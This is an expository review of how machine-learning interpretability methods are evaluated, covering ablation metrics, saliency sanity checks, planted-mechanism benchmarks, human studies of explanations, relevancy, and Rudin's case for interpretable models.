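Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, criticize earlier benchmarks for assuming that a trained model matches the process that generated its data. One of their own image tests shows why a low score is hard to interpret. They placed geometric shapes and pictures of dinosaurs on textured backgrounds in every combination equally often, so the background did not help identify the object. With a convolutional network, which builds up an image from small neighbouring regions, three attribution methods put more than 90% of the credit inside the object.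 With a vision transformer, which can combine any parts of an image from the start, the same methods put only about 70% there. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer's design is responsible, but the test cannot show whether the transformer used the background more or the methods describe transformers less accurately.

### Agreement with a simple surrogate

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. LIME chooses a surrogate for each prediction. In Liu and Udell's notation, it looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

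L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the original model and πₓ is a neighbourhood of the input x. L measures how badly the predictions of g and f disagree in that neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice LIME makes many variations of the input, runs the original model on them, and fits something like a short linear formula to the results. The size of L then serves as a check on the explanation. No answer key is necessary, because the original model supplies the answers.

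A surrogate can match a model's outputs without computing them the same way. For example, if two inputs are always equal in real data, a surrogate that uses the second can match a model that uses the first on every real case. Agreement can also be high just because one output is very common. If a model rejects 97% of loan applications, a surrogate that rejects every application agrees with it 97% of the time but explains none of the approvals.

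Low agreement is more informative. No linear surrogate can fit exclusive-or better than the constant 0.5, and an analyst can tell from the poor fit that a linear formula is the wrong kind of description. However, a surrogate that fits well near one input may fit poorly elsewhere. Liu and Udell cite a finding by Linden and colleagues that combining LIME's explanations of single predictions does not reliably represent the model as a whole.

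### Ablation

Ablation means removing or replacing part of the input, or part of the model, to see how the output changes. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right answer, uses ablation to test highlighted words. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class j on the full text x. Let r be the highlighted words, and x∖r the text without them. Then

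comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ,

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. Without the highlighted words the probability is 0.30, and on those words alone it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both results favour the highlighting, because high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency are good. Negative comprehensiveness would mean that removing the words that supposedly explain the prediction made the model more confident in it.

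Many methods score every word instead of highlighting some. *ERASER* handles these by taking the k highest-scoring words, where k is the average length of the passages people marked in that dataset. A second version repeats the calculation for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results, so the outcome depends less on the choice of k. The benchmark also includes results for random scores for comparison. *ERASER* offers the two formulas as measures of faithfulness, meaning whether the model relied on the words, but does not claim they are the best.

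The main objection is that ablated inputs are unlike the model's training data. A fall from 0.90 to 0.30 may mean that the missing words mattered, or only that the classifier behaves erratically on broken sentences. Frye and colleagues object to interventional Shapley values for essentially the same reason. One response is ROAR, a method that retrains the model on ablated data before measuring the fall. Ablated inputs then resemble the training data, but the result describes a new model, which may have learned to use words that the original ignored.

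Redundant words cause a separate problem. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", and either is enough for a negative verdict, deleting only one changes little. *ERASER* takes low comprehensiveness as a sign that the highlighted words had no influence, but here it would only mean that the highlighting was incomplete.

Developers can also raise the scores deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) combined classifiers with a procedure that detects ablated text and makes them respond to it differently. On a dataset of medical trial reports, randomly chosen words had a comprehensiveness of 0.05 without the procedure, and words chosen by LIME had 0.16. With the procedure, the random words scored 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2. A high score on these measures is therefore weak evidence if the developer had a reason to aim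 for it.

### Comparison with a randomised model

If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output toward the input, and made a new heatmap after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

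The simplest heatmap uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero while calculating the gradient, failed. In the first test, its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses neither a model nor training data. An outline of a bird seems a reasonable explanation for the answer "bird" whether or not it reflects how the model works, so a few attractive heatmaps are poor evidence that a method is descriptively accurate.

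For other methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. The bird was still visible in the heatmap after they randomised several blocks of layers. The old and new heatmaps also remained similar when they ranked pixels by the absolute size of their scores, but when the ranking included plus and minus signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost at once. Multiplying by the image leaves the image's own shapes in the heatmap, whatever the gradients are.

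Murdoch and colleagues cite this study as showing that many popular methods give similar results for trained and random models. This slightly overstates the finding, since only Guided Backpropagation and a method built on it clearly failed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later compared eight methods on images and found that those that leave the gradient calculation unmodified were all sensitive to randomisation.

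The test can rule a method out, but passing it doesn't establish that the method describes the model correctly. A method that used the network's weights to generate a meaningless pattern would pass, because it would produce a completely different heatmap for every network.

### Models with a planted mechanism

Researchers can know the correct interpretation of a model in advance if they choose how the model works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One is to compile a simple program into a network's weights, so that the network carries it out exactly. The other is to train an ordinary network in a way that forces it to follow a chosen mechanism. *InterpBench* (2024) combined these approaches to make 85 small networks for testing methods that trace a model's internal parts.

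Lee and colleagues built small networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour. In one network, some features cancel the effect of others. They compare this to a medical system that lowers a patient's estimated risk when their temperature is normal, unless they have just taken a fever-reducing drug. The table gives the mean squared error between each method's attributions and the correct ones, averaged over five trials.

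| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Logical "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 3.287 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.352 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |

Every method handles a plain weighted sum, but no method is best for every model. When two features cancel in the handmade network, the gradient inside it is zero, so gradient methods give neither feature any credit. Shapley value sampling tries many combinations of inputs and can detect the cancellation. LIME and KernelSHAP fit linear surrogates, and Lee and colleagues find that these two methods tend to do worse on strongly nonlinear models.

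Some of these errors do not misdescribe the model. Lee and colleagues derived the reference answers by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, and observing the effect, so a method that divides credit by another convention scores lower even when it applies that convention correctly. Knowing how the model works does not determine whether the credit should be (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5).

A planted mechanism can also reveal faulty software. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity with its activity on a reference input, had an average error of 62.9 on a handmade classifier with some irrelevant inputs. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalization step that Captum, a widely used software library, applied in the wrong place. After they corrected the bug, the average error was 0.000.

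For text, they trained a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever a certain trigger word appeared, and measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. On a version that responded to the trigger very reliably, deleting words one at a time scored a perfect 1.000, against 0.040 for Integrated Gradients. On a less reliable version, deletion scored 0.078. The trigger word is therefore a dependable reference for judging attributions only to the extent that the model has learned to respond to it.

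In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretations help predict what a model will do. They trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter language model to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees. Each tree used one to four of ten labelled fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. They trained some copies to give the true rule as their reason, others to give a false rule, and others to give no reason. A second language model received ten of a copy's answers, sometimes with the output of one interpretation method, and wrote a rule. A third applied that rule to 90 new inputs.

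The design guards against giving an interpretation method credit for information that was available anyway. Let D be the ten answers, V the copy's stated reasons, W the method's output, X a new input and Y the copy's answer to it. Zhong and colleagues prove that W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I is the conditional mutual information, or how much someone who already has D, V and X can learn about Y from W. If it is zero, the method cannot help, however detailed its output.

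| Information added to the ten answers | No stated reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Each figure is the share of new answers predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points. Relevance patching, a refinement of the gradient method, gained 3.7 to 6.4 points over the ten answers alone. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, and circuit tracing, which maps how internal parts affect one another, gave no reliable gain. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark for methods that examine a network's internal parts, also supports attribution methods and casts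 doubt on using sparse autoencoders to find variables that researchers already know are there.

The accuracy figures depend on both the quality of the interpretation and the second model's ability to use it, so Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the written rule named the right fields. For copies that gave no reason, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. With trees of four fields, relevance patching still identified many of the right fields, but predictions were only about 61% correct because the numerical cut-offs remained hard to work out. The internal scores help explain the difference between methods. Scores from gradient methods depended largely on whether a field was part of the rule, while those from the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate states into words, depended mostly on which field it was.

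A simple program with no access to the network's internals scored 78.5% on the copies that gave false reasons, almost the same as relevance patching, which makes the gains look smaller. The program took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten answers. But it assumed in advance that the rule was a tree, which an auditor of a real model could not do.

The answer key covers which fields and cut-offs determine the copies' answers but not the internal steps, because Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the copies store their rules as trees. They argue that methods that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This assumes that a rule planted by brief extra training is easier to find than one a model picks up in ordinary training. The assumption is plausible for a tree with at most four fields, but the benchmark does not test it.

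## Relevancy and whether an interpretation answers someone's question

An interpretation can describe a model correctly and still leave its reader's question unanswered. In the *Pando* experiment, the best method often identified the fields in a four-field rule, but anyone who wanted to predict the model's answers also needed the numerical cut-offs. Murdoch and colleagues require an interpretation to be relevant as well as accurate, and they define it as relevant if it "provides insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem".

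The audience is the people who will use the interpretation, with the knowledge they already have. The problem is what they want to find out or decide. Murdoch and colleagues don't define insight, but they write that people often use it to guide communication, actions and discovery, so the audience should presumably learn something that bears on the problem. For example, an interpretation might show that a model assigns a higher risk to older pneumonia patients. This wouldn't help a doctor who wants to know which patients are in danger, because doctors already know it, but it would help an engineer check whether the model has learned basic medical facts. So it makes little sense to call a method such as SHAP relevant without naming an audience and a problem.

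Relevancy can affect which model an analyst chooses as well as how they present it. Genomic datasets may have thousands or millions of features, too many to discuss. Murdoch and colleagues describe a study of fruit flies and roundworms in which the researchers used a model with a penalty that removes most of the variables. The remaining interactions fit on heatmaps small enough for a person to analyze.

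Some problems need no interpretation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of sorting mail by postal code. They argue that people can do without explanations when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when long use has shown that a system works. People need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from the system, as with the employer in Lipton's example.

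### Four readers of one genomics model

Murdoch and colleagues illustrate relevancy with a genomics model. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want "different (yet consistent)" interpretations of it. The patient might ask about their own risk, the biologist about which genes act together, and the statistician about how certain the estimates are. Murdoch and colleagues do not explain what "consistent" requires, which matters most when one reader gets a simplified interpretation.

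At a minimum, all the versions should be able to be true of the model at once. But this is too weak. Imagine a model in which gene variant A adds 8 percentage points to the predicted risk of a disease for people who also have variant B, and subtracts 2 points for people who don't. If 30% of the people with A also have B, the average effect of A is

0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1 point.

The statistician receives both effects, while patients receive a leaflet saying that A raises the predicted risk by one point on average. The two versions are consistent, but a patient with A and without B will conclude from the leaflet that A raises her own predicted risk, when it actually lowers it by two points.

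A better requirement is that a simplified version not lead readers to an answer the full version contradicts. The patient could be told, "A lowers the risk that the model predicts for you by about two points." This sentence is as short as the one in the leaflet and doesn't mention B, but it answers her question correctly.

Interpretations can also look inconsistent when they aren't, as with the two correct sets of attributions for the model whose inputs are always equal. An engineer and a scientist could each get the version they need, as long as each version is labeled with what it measures.

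### Ways to show that an interpretation is relevant

Murdoch and colleagues complain that researchers often invent a new kind of output without asking which real problems it can solve. The stronger of the two ways they describe to show relevancy is to use the method to solve a problem in its field, as some of them did by finding candidate gene interactions with a modified random forest. They call relevancy "indisputable" in such cases. That holds for the researchers who solved the problem, but it may not hold for other users, who often know the method far less well.

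The second way is to run a study with people, for instance by asking how much they trust a model's predictions. Murdoch and colleagues consider such studies vital but warn that they rely on crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, instead of experts in the field. A crowd worker lacks the knowledge of biology to judge a ranking of genes, so the worker's opinion is weak evidence of whether a biologist would learn anything from it.

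Doshi-Velez and Kim had already sorted evaluations into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | People use an explanation to predict the model's output |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal proxy for quality | A researcher shows that one model uses fewer features than another |

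Doshi-Velez and Kim's top level of evaluation consists of experiments with experts, so Murdoch and colleagues go too far in writing that studies with people can only use a general audience of crowd workers. Experiments with experts are expensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest shortening the task so that more experts will agree to take part. Crowd workers also suit some problems, such as checking an everyday fact.

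Evaluations that use simplified tasks or proxies are informative only if their results carry over to the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated, and they leave open which proxies suit which applications. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested one proxy, the number of operations needed to work out a model's output by hand. They asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for a given input, and again after a small change to that input. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. The count is therefore a reasonable proxy for how easily people can follow a model, but Slack and colleagues did not test whether following it leads to better decisions.

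### A visible model of apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested decisions in four experiments with 3,800 lay participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model had either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. On the typical apartments in the test, all four versions gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from the presentation.

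In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and were then tested on twelve more. Participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model. If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess of that prediction, u the participant's estimate of the price and a the actual price, the experiment measures

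- |m − g|, how well people can simulate the model;
- |m − u|, how far they depart from its advice;
- |a − u|, how wrong their final estimate is.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at simulating it. They reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, but they followed its advice no more closely. Following it would have helped them, since on typical apartments participants with a model did better than those without one, and the model alone did better still.

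The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its predictions were far too high. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave nearly the same results.

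Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display gave people too much to read and that they therefore overlooked the odd apartments. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw a model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, some participants read a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the weights essentially disappeared.

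A poor description of the model cannot explain these results, because the weights of a linear model describe it exactly. The weights helped people anticipate what the model would predict, but not recognize when to distrust it. One line of text about the bathrooms was more relevant to recognizing that than the complete formula.

### Deciding with explanations from language models

Language models usually add supporting details to their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls these details explanations, meaning reasons why the answer is correct, which may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. The researchers gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. They had prepared the answers with commercial chatbots and made half of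 them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table gives the share of participants who ended up with the right answer.

| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

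Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Average accuracy still rose by about three points, because the gain on right answers was larger than the loss on wrong ones. If Theta had nearly always been wrong, the explanations would have lowered average accuracy. Sources alone helped whether Theta was right or wrong, even though participants opened them only about 28% of the time. Most people in a pilot study had answered these questions wrongly, so participants' own knowledge was less useful here than it would be on ordinary questions.

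Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants followed the answers with contradictory explanations less often. Three explanations are a small sample, and Kim and colleagues had not planned the contradictions, but the result suggests that a visible flaw can be the most useful part of an explanation because it alerts people that the answer may be wrong. If a developer removed the contradiction without correcting the answer, people would lose that warning.

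Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were. Their 320 participants judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. A quarter saw only a description of the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Every participant made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether it was correct.

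Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People who read neutral explanations followed the prediction significantly more often than people who saw the prediction alone. An unplanned later analysis suggests that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy didn't rise. In the group without explanations, 24 of 80 people did better than the model, compared with 25 in the neutral group and 18 and 19 in the two persuasive groups, but these differences are not significant either. GPT-4o is an old model. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and do not expect very different results, though they haven't repeated the experiment with people.

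In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied fact-checking, where a reader can compare the explanation with documents. Their 208 crowd workers each judged eight claims using a system that gave a verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two pieces of evidence. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage. Participants mostly named the evidence as the most useful source of information, whether or not the system was right. Those who had explanations used the evidence less, but went back to it when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

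Warren and colleagues first asked a few people to decide whether each claim was true. These people often read the documents and ignored the system's verdicts and explanations. The explanations had little relevance to this task because the documents contained enough evidence to complete it. The researchers therefore changed the choice to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research" and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

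### Liking, trusting and deciding better

Studies often ask people what they think of explanations. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation and no sources scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Bare answers scored below 3, so people liked explanations, but their ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

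Warren and colleagues define trust as a willingness to rely on a system, and reliance as what people actually do. The two can differ, as they did for the people who reported more confidence in the two-feature apartment model but followed it no more closely. Greater reliance helps when the system is right and does harm when it is wrong, so a study has to report the two cases separately.

People can also understand a model better without changing their decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment in which Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn SHAP scores into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases, and they tended to do much better on a test of their understanding of the model's reasoning. But the stories did not affect whether people agreed with the model's decision.

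Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses "utility" for whether an explanation helps users achieve their goal, such as making more accurate decisions, and distinguishes it from plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. Utility is close to relevancy but stricter. An explanation may give someone insight into a problem without changing the outcome, perhaps because the person would have decided correctly anyway.

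The evidence that explanations improve decisions is weak overall. Marusich and colleagues cite a review by Schemmer and colleagues of earlier experiments, which found that people given explanations often decide no better than people given only the prediction. Some experiments did find a benefit, including one by Leichtmann and colleagues in which explanations helped people who were picking mushrooms. Explanations can still be relevant to other problems. An applicant who wants to challenge a refused loan needs to know the reasons for the refusal, whether or not those reasons would help a bank clerk make better decisions.

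### Audiences with several purposes

Even when "a particular audience" is one person, that person may have several purposes. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model's output to choose a treatment, has to justify the choice to the patient, and may also report the model's mistakes to its developers. Labels such as "expert" or "end user" don't distinguish between these purposes, and "end user" covers both the doctor and the patient.

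Suresh and colleagues describe what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge may come from formal study, practice with tools or personal experience, and it may concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. A patient with no training in machine learning may still notice an error that the model's developers missed. Needs range from long-term goals (such as understanding a model) through objectives (such as contesting a decision) to immediate tasks (such as detecting discrimination). The scheme helps people state precisely who an interpretation is for and what problem it should address, but it doesn't determine whose needs should come first when one display has to serve everyone.

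An interpretation is relevant if it gives its audience insight into a problem, even if that audience mainly wants reassurance. The patient's problem is whether to accept the recommendation, so an interpretation that showed the model to be unreliable would be highly relevant, however unwelcome. A soothing falsehood would not be relevant, even if it satisfied the patient. Suresh and colleagues list trust as one of the two long-term goals behind almost all the work they reviewed, but they note that better understanding may lower trust, as it did for the students who learned that the husky classifier relied on snow.

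### Measuring relevancy

Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge that improvements in relevancy are hard to measure. Once researchers choose an audience and a problem, they can at least measure performance, as Kim and colleagues did with the share of correct answers. But nobody knows how to compare a ten-point gain in answering trivia questions with a biologist discovering one useful gene interaction. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would give the method's performance on the task. Statistical analysis of the table might show which tasks have similar needs, for instance because users have little time or need to understand only one case. They acknowledge that filling in the table would be expensive, since every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

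A more serious worry is that a researcher can claim relevancy for any output by choosing a suitable audience afterwards. This is harder if the researcher names the audience and the problem beforehand and says what result would count as failure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did so by registering their hypotheses in advance, and their prediction that people would follow a simple, visible model more closely was wrong.

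Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whom Doshi-Velez and Kim cite, treated an explanation as a logical derivation of the event from laws and facts, which is the same whoever asks. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the context of the question determines what counts as an answer. "Why did the bank refuse this applicant?" may mean "why this applicant and not her neighbour?" or "why refuse her instead of offering a smaller loan?" Her lower income might correctly answer the first question, and a rule against small loans might correctly answer the second.

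Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on what a questioner may treat as relevant, so almost anything could explain anything. This objection applies less to the three criteria, because they also require an interpretation to be descriptively accurate. An applicant's interests can determine which facts about the model she should receive, but they cannot make a false account of the refusal acceptable. Accuracy does not exclude true but useless facts, such as the number of parameters in the bank's model, so someone also has to check whether the facts help the applicant understand or challenge the decision.

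## When the criteria conflict

Improving an interpretation on one of the three criteria may make it worse on another. Murdoch and colleagues describe a common conflict between predictive and descriptive accuracy. People can describe a simple model accurately because they can read it, but it may predict poorly when the data are complex. A neural network may predict much better on the same data, but it is harder to describe accurately what it has learned.

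In January 2019, Murdoch and colleagues wrote that practitioners are "often" faced with this trade-off. In the version published that October, they wrote "sometimes", which fits their examples better because several simple models in the paper predict well. In one example, researchers had to detect clouds in satellite images of the Arctic, where clouds and ice look alike. They explored the data, talked to climate scientists and found three features that were enough to tell the two apart. Because they had done the hard work of finding these features, a simple classifier that used nothing else matched experts' labels well.

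### How much accuracy a shorter model costs

Some algorithms put a price on simplicity. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes methods that search a family of models for the model f that minimizes

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × size(f).

For a list of if–then rules, size(f) can be the number of rules, and λ is the extra error the analyst will accept to have one fewer rule. Suppose a list of three rules gets 30% of cases wrong and a list of eight gets 27% wrong. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.33 and 0.35, so the algorithm picks the shorter list. With λ = 0.005, they are 0.315 and 0.31, so it picks the longer one.

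How much accuracy to give up for a shorter list depends on how people will use the list. Murdoch and colleagues say relevancy often plays a key role in this choice. Descriptive accuracy can matter more to someone checking a model for unfairness, while someone interpreting a model just to find better features may care only about predictive accuracy.

The stroke rule list gives up little accuracy. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, built it as an alternative to CHADS₂, a score that doctors calculate by adding points for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The designers of CHADS₂ calibrated it on 1,733 patients, while Letham and colleagues had data on 12,586 patients and 4,148 possible factors. Their algorithm first collects conditions that apply to enough patients, such as "diabetes and heart disease". It then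 adds, removes and reorders conditions at random, favouring lists that are short and fit the records. Letham and colleagues report that the resulting list of seven statements predicts strokes more accurately than CHADS₂ and that their method is about as accurate as the leading algorithms of the time.

Murdoch and colleagues warn that the rules may change when someone retrains the model, and the algorithm's design suggests why. It gives a probability to each of many possible lists. If several lists fit almost equally well, slightly different records can change which one comes first. Letham and colleagues say that another of their lists, which predicts who survived the Titanic, is possibly one of many accurate ones.

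### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations for high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine and criminal justice. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

She first denies that the trade-off is necessary. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests, she finds that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. The most accurate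 models the team found were sparse, so interpretability helped prediction in this project.

Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the black box, and people could use the explanation alone. A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and she concludes that nobody can trust it.

A surrogate can also match a model's predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. She objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't use it.

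Complicated models also leave more room for human error. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms that require three pieces of information. Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and prior offences. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

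This comparison is good evidence that the courts don't need a secret model, but it doesn't test a simple model against a complicated learned one. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if its owner published it.

Rudin proposes two legal rules. The stricter would forbid organizations to use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that the stricter rule, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from working in areas where machine learning might benefit society.

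### A surrogate's agreement and its own accuracy

Both rules depend on how well an interpretable model predicts, which an analyst can't work out from how often a surrogate agrees with a black box. Suppose a black box sorts 100 cases into two classes and gets 86 right, and a surrogate agrees with it on 85 of the 100. With only two classes, exactly one of the models is right in each of the 15 disagreements, so the surrogate's accuracy depends on how many of them are on cases the black box got wrong.

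| The 15 disagreements | Both right | Only the surrogate right | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on cases the black box got right | 71 | 0 | 71% |
| 13 on its right answers, 2 on its mistakes | 73 | 2 | 75% |
| 1 on a right answer, 14 on its mistakes | 85 | 14 | 99% |

The middle row shows roughly what would happen if the surrogate disagreed with the black box at random. In general, if the black box's accuracy is p and the two models' agreement is q, the surrogate's accuracy lies between |p + q − 1| and 1 − |p − q|.

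The surrogate matches the black box's outputs equally often in the first and last rows. But replacing the black box with the surrogate would lower accuracy by 15 percentage points in the first row and raise it by 13 in the last, where there would be no reason to keep the black box. An analyst considering a replacement should therefore test the surrogate against the recorded outcomes.

### Replies to Rudin

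Murdoch and colleagues largely share Rudin's preference. They favour a simple model over a complex one with post hoc interpretation whenever the simple model achieves "reasonable predictive accuracy and relevancy". In one respect, this favours simple models more than Rudin's stricter rule does, because reasonable accuracy could be somewhat lower than the black box's. But they believe that simple models fall short of reasonable accuracy "in many instances", so practitioners have to abandon them. Rudin has not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, although she allows that one may exist.

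Her claim that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates meant to reproduce a whole model. A partial explanation can be true, as "this classifier relies on snow" was for the husky classifier. The 90% figure is also less damaging than she suggests, since anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a given case. Her stronger objection is that two models can give the same answer for different reasons, which comparing their answers won't reveal.

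Post hoc interpretation can also be good enough to expose a fault. Rudin describes a neural network, trained on X-rays by Zech and colleagues, that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment and not the medical content. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem. A readable model also doesn't ensure that people notice its mistakes. In the apartment-price experiments, participants who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting its most inflated prediction.

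Rudin's case is weakest where the inputs have no meaning on their own, such as the pixels of an image. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. She also grants that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that many organizations have no analysts who can build them. She answers that when the stakes are high, avoiding a flawed model is worth the analysts' time.

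### How often simple models predict worse

More recent work supports Rudin on some prediction tasks. *Causal Rule Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites four studies from 2022 and 2023 in which interpretable models performed about as well as black boxes.

In simulations by Wu and colleagues, whether their simple method was more accurate than the alternatives depended on the amount of data. The method uses a weighted set of if–then rules to estimate how much a treatment changes the outcome for each individual. They compared it with other methods, including a causal forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. They generated data in 36 settings, so that they knew the true effects, and repeated each setting 100 times. With 5,000 individuals, the rules had larger errors than the other methods, and the gap widened as the number of true subgroups grew. With 10,000, the rules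 generally had the smallest errors.

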